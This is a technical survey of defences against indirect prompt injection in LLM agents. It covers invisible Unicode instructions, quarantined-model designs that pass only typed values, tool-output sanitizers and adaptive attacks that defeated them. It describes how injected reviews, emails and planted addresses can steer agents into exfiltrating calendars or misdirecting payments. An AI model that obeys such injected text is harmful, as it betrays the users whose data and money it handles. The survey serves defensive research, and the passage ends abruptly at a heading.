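A model maker's chatbot may remove invisible characters that the model itself would accept, so a company that builds an agent on the same model can't assume it gets that protection. *Amp Code*, a 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's security blog, Embrace The Red, says that OpenAI removes one class of these characters, while Claude, Gemini and Grok models interpret them as instructions. Rehberger had used them to attack Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, which then fixed the problem.

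Graves's results are consistent with this account of OpenAI. GPT-5.2 complied with 20.6% of the instructions in one family of characters and 0.1% of those in the other. Graves suggests that differences in tokenisers and training data caused this gap, but a filter that removed only one family would also produce it.

In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* showed Claude Code following invisible instructions in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a task. Agents are supposed to follow skills, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how they treat instructions in tool results. When Rehberger repeated it on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused to follow the instructions. Claude.ai had no such protection for skills at the time. Rehberger also scanned two public skill collections and found invisible characters but no sign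 of an attack. Most came from ordinary emoji, and a few from test cases for security scanners.

### What cleaning can break

Those emoji are one reason not to reject every message that contains an invisible character. Many emoji combine several symbols with joining characters, and some Indic scripts need joiners to display words correctly. Graves therefore advises against removing all zero-width characters. AWS notes that its filter turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, and regards this as a minor loss. That seems fair, but losing the joiners in a Hindi document would matter more. A developer could permit joiners only where the neighbouring characters need them, though this filter would take more work to write and test.

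Invisible text also has legitimate uses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes teachers hiding text in an assignment so that a chatbot's answer reveals a student who pasted in the whole page. The technique is the same as in an injection attack, so a filter will remove this text too. Filters would also remove the invisible marks that *Data Provenance Auditing* uses to check whether a model was trained on particular documents.

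Cleaning can change text that contains no attack. When *Attacking Only Half the Data* removed the zero-width characters that its own attack had inserted, 97% of documents matched the originals byte for byte. The other 3% differed because NFKC normalisation had also changed characters in the original text.

Normalising can cause errors where exact bytes matter, even if it changes only one. As with DNSSEC, changing signed text invalidates the signature, so software has to verify the signature before normalising. If the model reads a normalised file name, its request for that file may fail on a system that treats the original and normalised spellings as different names. NFKC can also turn two different customer names into one. The software can avoid both problems with names by keeping the originals and giving the model short labels, such as "file 3", which it converts back when the model makes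 a request.

### Instructions in ordinary words

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) groups disguises by whether they hide text from people, get it past filters or get it past the model's own safety training. Normalisation undoes many of those aimed at people or filters, such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. It doesn't affect misspelling, translation or rewording, which change the words themselves.

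Filters that search for suspicious phrases are meant to cover this gap. *Antares-Smaug* compared a filter designed around four known families of attack with a more general one. Both cleaned characters and deleted sentences that matched a list of typical injection phrases. According to the paper's subtitle, such filters "miss unseen generalisations" of the attacks.

Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that succeeded despite their defences were plain instructions in the visible text of the page. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside code blocks, where normalisation can miss them. In the remaining 20%, the user's own question resembled the injected task.

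All four Unicode normal forms leave ASCII text (the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation) unchanged. Most English sentences contain only ASCII characters, so normalisation does not alter a payload written in everyday English. Cleaning still makes such a payload easier to catch, because people and detectors can then read the same words as the model.

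## Passing only numbers, booleans and fixed choices to the model that acts

A payload in everyday English can enter through any field that allows it. Software can block such payloads by keeping those fields away from the model that chooses actions. Another model reads the text, and the software passes on only a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance. This limits the agent more when the task needs the text itself than when it needs only a few facts from it.

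### Handling text by reference

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the design has to stay safe when that happens. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and moves data between the models.

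Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller an instruction to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as $VAR1. It then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the reply to the user, so none of the email's text enters the privileged model's context.

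The value can't change the command, just as in a parameterised query, but it can still do harm wherever it ends up. Willison warns, for example, that a hijacked summary might persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

The privileged model can store, forward or display text it has not read, but it can't base a decision on that text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on software repair. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs in the test. When only the quarantined model could read the bug reports and nothing passed between the two models, the agent fixed none, because the privileged model received no description of the bugs.

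Willison's proposal already made an exception for classification. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Willison still called the whole solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A 2025 note points readers to CaMeL, a more developed system from Google DeepMind.

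### Six designs and what injected text can still change

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes Willison's idea among six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still change |
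|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, which software or another model combines with the rest | The value for that document |
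| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted text by reference | The text behind the reference |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The request that the model drew from the message |

Of these designs, map-reduce relies most directly on restricted values. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no to indicate whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a convincing invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

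The same reasoning applies to a tool that ranks job applicants. A separate model reads each résumé and extracts facts such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the applicants. An applicant can inflate their own figures but can't tell the tool to ignore a rival. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest turning the patient's account into a form with no open-ended answers. The chatbot would keep most of its usefulness only if symptoms fit a rigid format.

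They ran no experiments. They used case studies to reason through what each design would allow, and concluded that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where a developer can decide in advance which facts matter.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, turned Willison's exception into a general method, which they revised in 2026. The quarantined model may read anything, but it may send the privileged model only four types of value:

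- **Integers**, which convey a quantity. A command, they argue, needs some free text.
- **Floating-point numbers**, which cover more quantities but are still only numbers.
- **Booleans**, which amount to a choice between 0 and 1.
- **Multiple choice**, meaning a string from a finite list that the developer wrote.

A message can combine several values if each has one of these types. The quarantined model can also store free text in variables that the privileged model cannot read, as in Willison's design.

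Numbers, booleans and fixed choices, which also appear in JSON Schema, can protect an agent even when the source is entirely prose, such as an email. The developer has the quarantined model answer a question about the email and strictly validates the answer.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the defence. The bug-fixing figures below are from the 2026 revision.

| Task | What the privileged model receives | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
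|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Integer scores based on product reviews | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging a meeting | Time slots from a fixed weekly timetable | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Numbers that locate the faulty code | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The agent had to buy products that matched 500 written requests in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million real product listings. The shop had no reviews, so the researchers used GPT-4o to write some. The attacker added text to one review of the right product to make the agent buy something else.

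In the defended version, a quarantined model reads each review separately and returns two integers, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. With nine reviews, if a hijacked model returns the lowest possible score for one, the median moves at most to the next score down. The protection fails if an attacker controls most of the reviews.

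Utility is low with or without the defence because the shop is a hard test. The small rise is three requests out of 500, so it shows only that the defence did not noticeably reduce utility.

In the calendar experiment, 100 pairs of simulated people arranged meetings by email, choosing from 63 one-hour slots, nine a day for seven days. The quarantined model read the emails and returned a list of the slots the other person had suggested. The privileged model saw this list and the user's private calendar, but not the emails. The attacker's emails asked for the entire calendar, and an attack counted as successful if the agent's reply contained a secret code from the calendar.

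The meeting's topic or video link is free text, so the quarantined model stores it in a variable and the software inserts it into the calendar event. If the privileged model later reads the event's description, it will be exposed to any instructions injected there. The software would therefore have to treat the description as untrusted for as long as the event exists.

**Bug fixing.** The test used real problem reports from public software projects. In the 2025 design, the quarantined model reads the report and a read-only copy of the code. It returns the faulty file's position in a sorted list and the relevant line numbers. Ordinary code checks these values and adds preset limits on the repair. The privileged model then opens the file, writes a repair and runs the project's tests without seeing the report.

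### Why only bug fixing lost utility

A shopper can decide what to buy using a few scores, and two people can schedule a meeting by exchanging times. In both cases, the developer could list the useful answers before anyone wrote a review or an email.

A bug report contains information that is harder to list in advance. Suppose a user reports that a program sorts blank entries to the top when they belong at the bottom. The privileged model can use the line numbers to find the sorting code, but that code runs without errors and may not show which order the user wanted. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in finding and repairing bugs.

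The loss was larger in the 2025 version, where utility fell from 49.7% to 14.6%. The defended agent kept about 29% of the undefended agent's success rate in 2025 and about 66% in the revision. The revised instructions also mention related code, such as code that may call the faulty part, and this better information may explain part of the difference.

A change in the attack may also have helped. In 2025, the researchers scored the defended agent on reports that included the attack, an instruction not to fix the bug. A quarantined model that followed it would have sent a useless location. The revised attack is an instruction to produce an unwanted file in addition to the repair, so a hijacked model would be less likely to neglect the bug.

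Hu and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, recovered the loss by letting the model that had read the report send hints of up to 100 characters. With these hints, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent. Because hints are free text, which can carry injected instructions, they also added a detector for such instructions and a warning to the privileged model.

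An adaptive attack still succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded, which suggests that the outcome depended partly on chance. They acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. They object to typed values because a fixed set of fields takes a lot of work to design for each task and is hard to maintain over a long task.

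### How much a type narrows the channel

A field with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, and the capacities of separate fields add up. The table compares the capacities of several kinds of value.

| What reaches the privileged model | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of 63 time slots | 63 | Just under 6 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 6.9 bits |
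| A date with a four-digit year | About 3.65 million | 21.8 bits |
| A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores | 63³⁰ | 179 bits |
| A 100-character hint in printable ASCII | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| A 255-byte string | 256²⁵⁵ | 2,040 bits |

The last row is the longest single string a DNS TXT record can contain. It can carry about 340 times as much as a time slot. The 30-character name comes from a design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a coding agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside software. They think an injected instruction is unlikely to survive the formatting. But 30 characters can hold several words, so the name is more like a short free-text field than a fixed choice.

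These figures are upper limits on the amount of information passed and do not measure danger. A single bit can do damage if it decides whether to approve a payment. Limiting the number of choices helps in practice because a developer can check what the agent would do for each one. This is possible for 63 time slots but not for every 255-byte string.

Lists need their own length limit, because every item adds capacity. Six time slots can carry almost 36 bits, and a list of unlimited length, like an integer with no set range, can carry any number of bits. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of arrays in their revision.

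Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) give an explicit bound for a very narrow channel in *L3M*, a system built at Amazon for running agents. A small program has a quarantined model read a web page and answer a question, such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular component. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and converts a failure, a timeout or any other reply to "unclear". A malicious page therefore has at most log₂ 3 bits of influence over the acting agent in each call.

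The bound holds only if the timing of the call and any failures carry no information beyond the answer. It applies to a single call, so an agent that asks 20 questions about a page could receive up to about 32 bits. Eisenach and colleagues add that the bound limits influence but does not ensure that the answer is correct.

### Whether such values can carry an instruction

Jacob and colleagues claim that their four types make prompt injection impossible. The claim holds for the value itself, because an attacker can't add a sentence to a number or to a string that the developer wrote. Whether the whole agent is safe depends on further assumptions.

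This defense requires that the list of choices contain no outside text. If software built the list from product names on a web page, whoever named the products would be writing part of the privileged model's input. The defense also requires ordinary code to check every answer, because a quarantined model that an attacker controls may ignore the instruction to answer with one word.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents and how information flows through them, in which developers explicitly mark the answers they decide to trust. In its example, a quarantined model assigns an email to a category, which the agent uses as the subject of its reply. The program maps the model's answer to one of a small set of known categories before relabeling it as trusted. The paper says the risk of relabeling it may be insignificant, depending on the scenario.

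The privileged model must also have no other source of untrusted text. The shopping design treats reviews as untrusted, but the agent still reads product descriptions, which on many sites come from outside sellers. In the bug-fixing design, the privileged model receives a file number and then reads the file, which is safe only if no attacker has written any of the project's code or comments. Eisenach and colleagues likewise note that their reader gives no protection if the agent also fetches the page itself.

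This assumption is hard to meet on web pages, which mix trusted and untrusted text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders before the agent sees it. The agent can then ask a quarantined model questions about any placeholder. For each question, the agent chooses whether the answer must be a boolean, an integer, a floating-point number, a date or one of several options. Because the agent makes these choices as it works, the developer doesn't have to design a schema for each task.

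This flexibility could let the agent rebuild hidden text by asking many small questions. Nikolić and colleagues instruct the agent not to do this, and the software also enforces limits. Every numeric question needs a minimum and a maximum, a list can have at most ten options, and the agent can ask at most five questions about each placeholder. The answers to five ten-option questions carry about 17 bits in total.

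The tests covered three agents on 100 tasks across ten websites built for the study, and on 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. On the purpose-built websites, utility was about the same with the defence as without it, even in tasks that required information from hidden text. On GitLab it fell somewhat, because some tasks, such as finding the name or email address of a project's most active contributor, needed the text itself.

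The attack tests used a different agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and never with the placeholders. The rate rose to 6% when the researchers wrongly labelled one untrusted element as trusted, so the guarantee depends on correct labels. The researchers expect website owners to supply the labels. When they had a model infer them from the page's structure, it missed 8.5% of the groups of elements on GitLab, 5.8% on Booking.com and none on Reddit.

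### What the attack tests measured

The zero attack success rates confirm that the software worked as designed, but they do not independently test the claim that typed values are safe. Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each task and checked for one particular outcome, such as an unwanted file in the repair. None of those texts could reach the privileged model, so a more persuasive text would presumably have done no better.

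The attack success rates without the defense are less likely to hold for newer models, which resist crude attacks much better than the GPT-4o used in the shopping and calendar agents. Adding typed values to a current model would probably help less on the same tests, although the protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

Hu and colleagues offer some evidence for assuming that the quarantined model will be taken over. In a separate part of their adaptive attack, they got the model that reads bug reports to copy out text chosen by the attacker in every attempt. An attacker could equally make such a model return any score, date or option that the software allows. Attacks through false values therefore remain possible, and Jacob and colleagues exclude them from their claim. In their example, someone could mislead an agent that trades shares based on social media by posting many negative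 comments about a company.

### Design work, running costs and tasks that need text

Jacob and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be hard to find a set of fields that preserves utility, as their bug-fixing results show.

Running a second model adds a moderate cost. On Nikolić and colleagues' own websites, a task typically cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with their placeholders as with the undefended agent. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because hiding irrelevant text made the pages easier to navigate. Hu and colleagues' hints roughly doubled the cost of fixing a bug.

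For the GitLab tasks that needed text, Nikolić and colleagues added a fallback. Once the agent declares the task unsolvable, the quarantined model may return a string if the user approves it. The user sees the question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and can edit or reject it. This restored utility to the undefended level, assuming that users would not approve anything malicious. Willison doubted in 2023 that approval would work well, because people who face constant requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The fallback at least limits the requests to tasks that the agent can't finish with typed answers.

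## Using a model to extract or clean free text

Asking the user to approve hidden text is impractical for an assistant that summarises emails all day, and a schema can reject little in an email body. Researchers have therefore tried using a language model as the validator. In tool result parsing, the model extracts the values the agent expects from each tool result. In a tool-output firewall, the model rewrites the result to remove any instructions it finds.

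### Tool result parsing

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe that tools often return more than the agent needs. To send an email, an agent needs one address, but a contacts tool may also return a phone number, a description and some comments, any of which could contain injected instructions. The values the agent needs usually have a known format, as dates do, and often a sensible range, such as 0 to 120 for an age.

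Their extraction module works in three steps:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the software asks the model what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. The model answers before it sees the result, so a payload there can't affect the answer.
2. After the tool runs, the software gives the model the result and the list of expected data. The model copies out the matching values and writes "None" for any that are missing.
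3. The agent receives only these values and carries on with the task.

The list works like a schema written for a single call, except that the model both writes the rules and applies them. Yu and colleagues describe no further check by ordinary code, so if a payload succeeded, the model could return a sentence where the agent expected a date.

Extraction also does little for an email that the user wants summarised, because the expected value is the whole body. A second module handles long text. The software shows the text to the model and checks whether it makes a tool call, which plain data shouldn't cause. If the model makes no call, the agent gets the text unchanged. Otherwise, the software either rejects the result or asks the model to delete the words that triggered the call. This module detects an injection by whether the model follows it, so it could miss a payload that only works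 alongside the user's request.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three fixed attacks. The table shows attack success for the strongest attack, and utility without an attack.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Extraction | Both modules | Utility: undefended | Extraction | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% | 4.53% | 0.53% | 61.86% | 54.64% | 48.45% |
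| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.23% | 1.69% | 0.00% | 49.48% | 38.14% | 28.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.82% | 2.00% | 0.11% | 83.51% | 63.92% | 45.36% |

With both modules, attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent using gpt-oss-120b completed 13 fewer of the benchmark's 97 tasks, and the one using Qwen3-32B lost nearly half its utility. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning made extraction more accurate but made the second module less accurate, because the model more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted something needed for the task.

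A simpler defence blocked attacks nearly as well as extraction alone. When a model chose the necessary tools in advance and the agent could use no others, attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 5.69% of the time and utility was 64.95%. Extraction lowered attack success by about one more percentage point, but utility was ten points lower. The main argument for parsing is therefore the very low attack success rates with both modules.

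With both modules, gpt-oss-120b completed more tasks under the strongest attack (52.37%) than without an attack (48.45%). The mix of tasks is a likely cause, because each task counts once without an attack, whereas the attacked runs repeat the office tasks more often than the others. The undefended agent showed the same pattern under the weakest attack, completing 64.49% of tasks against 61.86% without an attack. Yu and colleagues attribute the defended agent's gain to the defence working as intended during attacks, but this is less likely because removing a payload can at best return the agent to its normal performance.

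### The tool-output firewall

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) run a model before and after each tool call. The first, the Minimizer, removes private information that the tool doesn't need. The second, the Sanitizer, reads the tool's result together with the user's task and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. The agent sees only the rewritten version, which is still ordinary text that it can summarise or quote.

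The table shows the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer worked best on its own. The Minimizer mainly stopped attempts to steal data, but it also removed details that the tools needed, so adding it to the Sanitizer only reduced utility.

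Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks in which the Sanitizer reduced utility in at least two of three runs. In two of these tasks, the Sanitizer had deleted necessary information. They attribute the other seven to the agent, because the sanitized text still contained the necessary information. The rewriting may have contributed to those seven too, since the agent had done better with the original text.

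An earlier defence, *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), deletes suspicious passages and leaves the rest of the text alone. A guard model checks whether a tool result contains an injected instruction and, if so, copies it out. Ordinary software then finds the copied words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. This suits tasks that depend on exact wording better than a full rewrite does.

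With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, PromptArmor reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 54.53% to zero and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results. The guard has to be reasonably capable. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean results. With reasoning turned on, it instead missed 75.71% of the contaminated ones. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

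### Fixed and adaptive attacks

These low rates come from attacks the researchers fixed in advance, many of them built around recognisable phrases or formatting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) both argue that such evidence alone is not enough to consider a defence robust.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a harder test of their own defence on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They began with a standard attack and, where it failed, tried seven fixed templates that rely on deception instead of obvious commands. Where those also failed, a language model with information about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts. The table shows how much each stage added to attack success.

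| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Deceptive templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the Sanitizer had a non-trivial failure rate only against the adaptive attack. But in their own figures, the fixed templates, which were not adapted to the Sanitizer, also succeeded in one case out of eight.

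Few cases were left to attack with PromptArmor, which is the only reason the adaptive attack looks weaker against it. The attack succeeded in about an eighth of those cases and a fifth of the cases left with Sanitizer.

They think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the result and explains what it removed, whereas PromptArmor has to recognise and copy out the injected passage. That is plausible, but the test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

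Shi and colleagues had reported a much better result for PromptArmor. In their own adaptive test, an automated attacker succeeded only 0.34% of the time. But the attacker seems to have been weak, so the test is limited evidence of how PromptArmor would perform against a stronger one. Its attacks succeeded against undefended agents only 36.99% of the time, compared with 70.48% for attacks the same program developed without PromptArmor in place. The program apparently made its attacks less persuasive while trying to evade PromptArmor, and still failed to get them through.

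*AutoDojo* independently evaluated DataFilter, a model trained to remove injected instructions from tool results, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. With DataFilter in place, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time. The adaptive attacker had six rounds per target and was told only whether each attempt had worked, not which defence it faced. Its success rate without any defence was 52.4%, so DataFilter reduced it by more than a third.

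The cleaner did worst when the user let outside text determine the agent's actions, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. On such tasks, DataFilter and two other filters each let adaptive attacks through about half the time. A to-do list consists of instructions, so a cleaner would need to identify who wrote each one, and the text may not show that.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

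Bhagwatkar and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks give misleading results even for the attacks they include. They found two faults in AgentDojo:

- Some injected text replaces information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then fails even if it ignores the attack.
- Some scoring rules are too rigid. In one Slack task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the benchmark counts the task as done only if that person's inbox gains exactly one message. An agent that sends the right summary and one other message fails.

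Correcting these faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under a standard attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. The second complaint is partly a disagreement about how to define utility under attack, because AgentDojo's designers deliberately excluded runs with harmful side effects from that measure. Neither fault explains the Sanitizer's zero attack success rate, which depends on a separate check.

Their more serious criticism is of Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection and counts any use of it as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The benchmark also measures utility by whether the agent called the expected tools, so a model that calls every tool gets a perfect score. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility, so a defence that deleted everything would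 look ideal.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using the last two benchmarks in future security evaluations. This weakens their main claim of perfect security on four benchmarks, which include these two. On the original Agent Security Bench, attacks also still succeeded 16.33% of the time with the Sanitizer, which they attribute to attack tools that do nothing harmful.

### The validator as a target

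A model that cleans free text can itself be injected, because it has to read the attacker's text. A conventional validator doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same rules to every string and nothing in the string can change them. If an injection succeeds, the cleaning model may leave the payload in place or write a new version of it.

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) object to runtime defences of this kind because the decision to allow an action depends on a model that may have read the injected text. They cite the Sanitizer's 30% failure rate and add that the firewall doesn't check where the agent's actions send data or money.

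Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe their firewall, the Sanitizer, as a "limited-privilege LLM". It has no tools, so a payload that takes it over can't make it send an email or move money. The payload must also get past two models, the Sanitizer and then the agent.

Shi and colleagues' results support the idea that a cleaner is harder to fool than an agent. Attacks on an undefended agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded about 55% of the time, but the same model missed only 0.13% of contaminated results when it was used to look for injected instructions. However, these were fixed attacks aimed at the agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a guard model may itself be vulnerable to injection, and an attacker who expects a guard can write text aimed at both models.

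Giving the cleaning model no tools offers limited protection, because its output goes straight to the model that acts. An attacker who controls that output can still try to use the agent's tools, and Hu and colleagues' attack on their bug-report reader showed that such control is possible. Willison's quarantined model also has no tools, but his design is safe because the privileged model never reads the quarantined model's output.

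The two models may also share weaknesses, especially if a developer uses the same one for both jobs, as Yu and colleagues did. A second reading lowers the attack success rate but, unlike an integer field, does not set a fixed limit on what can get through.

A developer can reduce the exposure to injected instructions by having ordinary code check every extracted value that has a fixed format. The agent would then depend on the model's judgement only for the free text it needs.

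Lim and colleagues remove suspicious text with fixed rules instead of a model. They do use a model to reconsider some actions that other rules have refused, but never an action directed at an address or account that appears in the removed text. In a test without the rule-based cleaner, that model approved a payment to the attacker's account. With the cleaner, the removed text included that account, so the software never asked the model about the payment.

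Injected text cannot change how a fixed rule works, but the rule covers only the patterns its programmers thought of. Lim and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in their standard AgentDojo tests. They recorded a 1.4% success rate for a separate set of banking attacks, which an attacker program had developed against a different defence.

### Results on newer models

Much of this evidence involves models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested a cleaner from a defence called DRIFT that removes text conflicting with the user's request. They used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, each as both agent and cleaner.

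With the cleaner, average attack success fell from 17.0% to 6.6%. It fell from 11.1% to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.9% to 5.0% for GLM-5. When there was no attack, utility was 98.0% with the cleaner and 95.3% without it, so cleaning doesn't have to reduce utility as much as it did in Yu and colleagues' tests.

The attacks that still succeeded were mostly false statements rather than direct requests. Zhang and colleagues wrote several versions of each attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some told the agent what to do, while others misstated the facts or the meaning of a figure. With the cleaner in place, direct requests succeeded 2.4% of the time, false statements about what the agent had read 9.5%, and false statements about the current state of affairs 12.1%.

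The cleaner completely removed about four-fifths of the direct requests but only about a third of these false statements. It looks for instructions, and a false statement may not contain one. The difference remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

A more capable model isn't always safer for reading untrusted text. In tests of agents, *INFUSE* (2026) found attack success rates on one measure of 26.3% for GPT-5, 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as steps it had to complete before the user's task. Extracting or cleaning text is a different task, so these rates don't transfer directly, but they are a reason to test a model in that role before relying on it.

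More elaborate cleaning can also leave a substantial risk. *PARSE* (2026) describes a multi-step cleaner for documents that professionals use. Attacks still succeeded 15.6% of the time with this cleaner, the lowest rate among the study's six main conditions.

### Text that the task needs in full

Cleaning can damage a document even when no attack succeeds, because legitimate text also contains instructions, such as requests in emails and commands in manuals. If a user wants a manual translated, a cleaner that removes the commands leaves gaps in the translation. An attack success rate doesn't measure this loss, because a model that ignores an instruction and one that translates it both count as secure.

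Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, designed a test that distinguishes treating inserted text as data from ignoring it. They give a model a task, such as listing every university mentioned in a text, and insert into the text a question that mentions another university. A model that obeys the inserted text answers the question, one that treats it as data adds the university to its list, and one that ignores it leaves the university out. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't answer the question. Fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the inserted text.

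None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences they tested scored high on both. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security but 67.7% fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash had 63.4% security and 90.4% fidelity. With the inserted text in tool results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all reached 100% security, but their fidelity was only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. These tests measured the models and their built-in defences, not separate cleaners. A separate cleaner might well lose more fidelity, since its purpose is to remove such text.

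Hermon and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why no single setting suits every application. Let α be the probability that a passage is malicious, C_sec the cost of a successful attack, and C_fid the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Deleting is therefore cheaper when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

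If an attack would do 99 times as much harm as losing a harmless passage, as it might for an agent that makes payments, the software should delete anything with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. That threshold rises to 90% if losing a harmless passage would do nine times as much harm as an attack, as it might in translation.

Training can improve both sides of this trade-off. Hermon and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had a defence against injection. They trained it to prefer treating inserted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which the extra training did not include, the share of cases in which the model treated the text as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%. It obeyed the text in fewer than 1% of cases.

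## Valid but false values, and checks on the agent's actions

A cleaner that removes every instruction from a tool result can still leave false information in it. Yu and colleagues give an example in discussing the limitations of tool result parsing. A user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John. The agent looks up the doctor's email address, finds text that gives an attacker's address instead, and sends the money there. The attacker's address is in a valid format, so a parser told to extract one email address extracts it. The text contains no instruction, and the agent calls only the tools the user would expect.

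### Well-formed, authentic and true

A value is well-formed if it matches its schema. It is authentic if it comes unchanged from its apparent source. The doctor's address is true if money sent there reaches the doctor.

A value can have almost any combination of these properties. A false address that the attacker published on their own page is both well-formed and authentic, and a digital signature would confirm its origin, just as DNSSEC would for a hostile domain owner's records. An address in the clinic's own directory can be authentic but false without an attacker, because the doctor changed it last year. A true address can appear in an anonymous comment, or fail the schema because of a stray space.

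Software can check the format using only the message and the schema. To check the origin, it needs a signature or a channel that outsiders can't write to. It can check whether the value is true only by comparing it with another source, which may also be wrong.

### How often false values work

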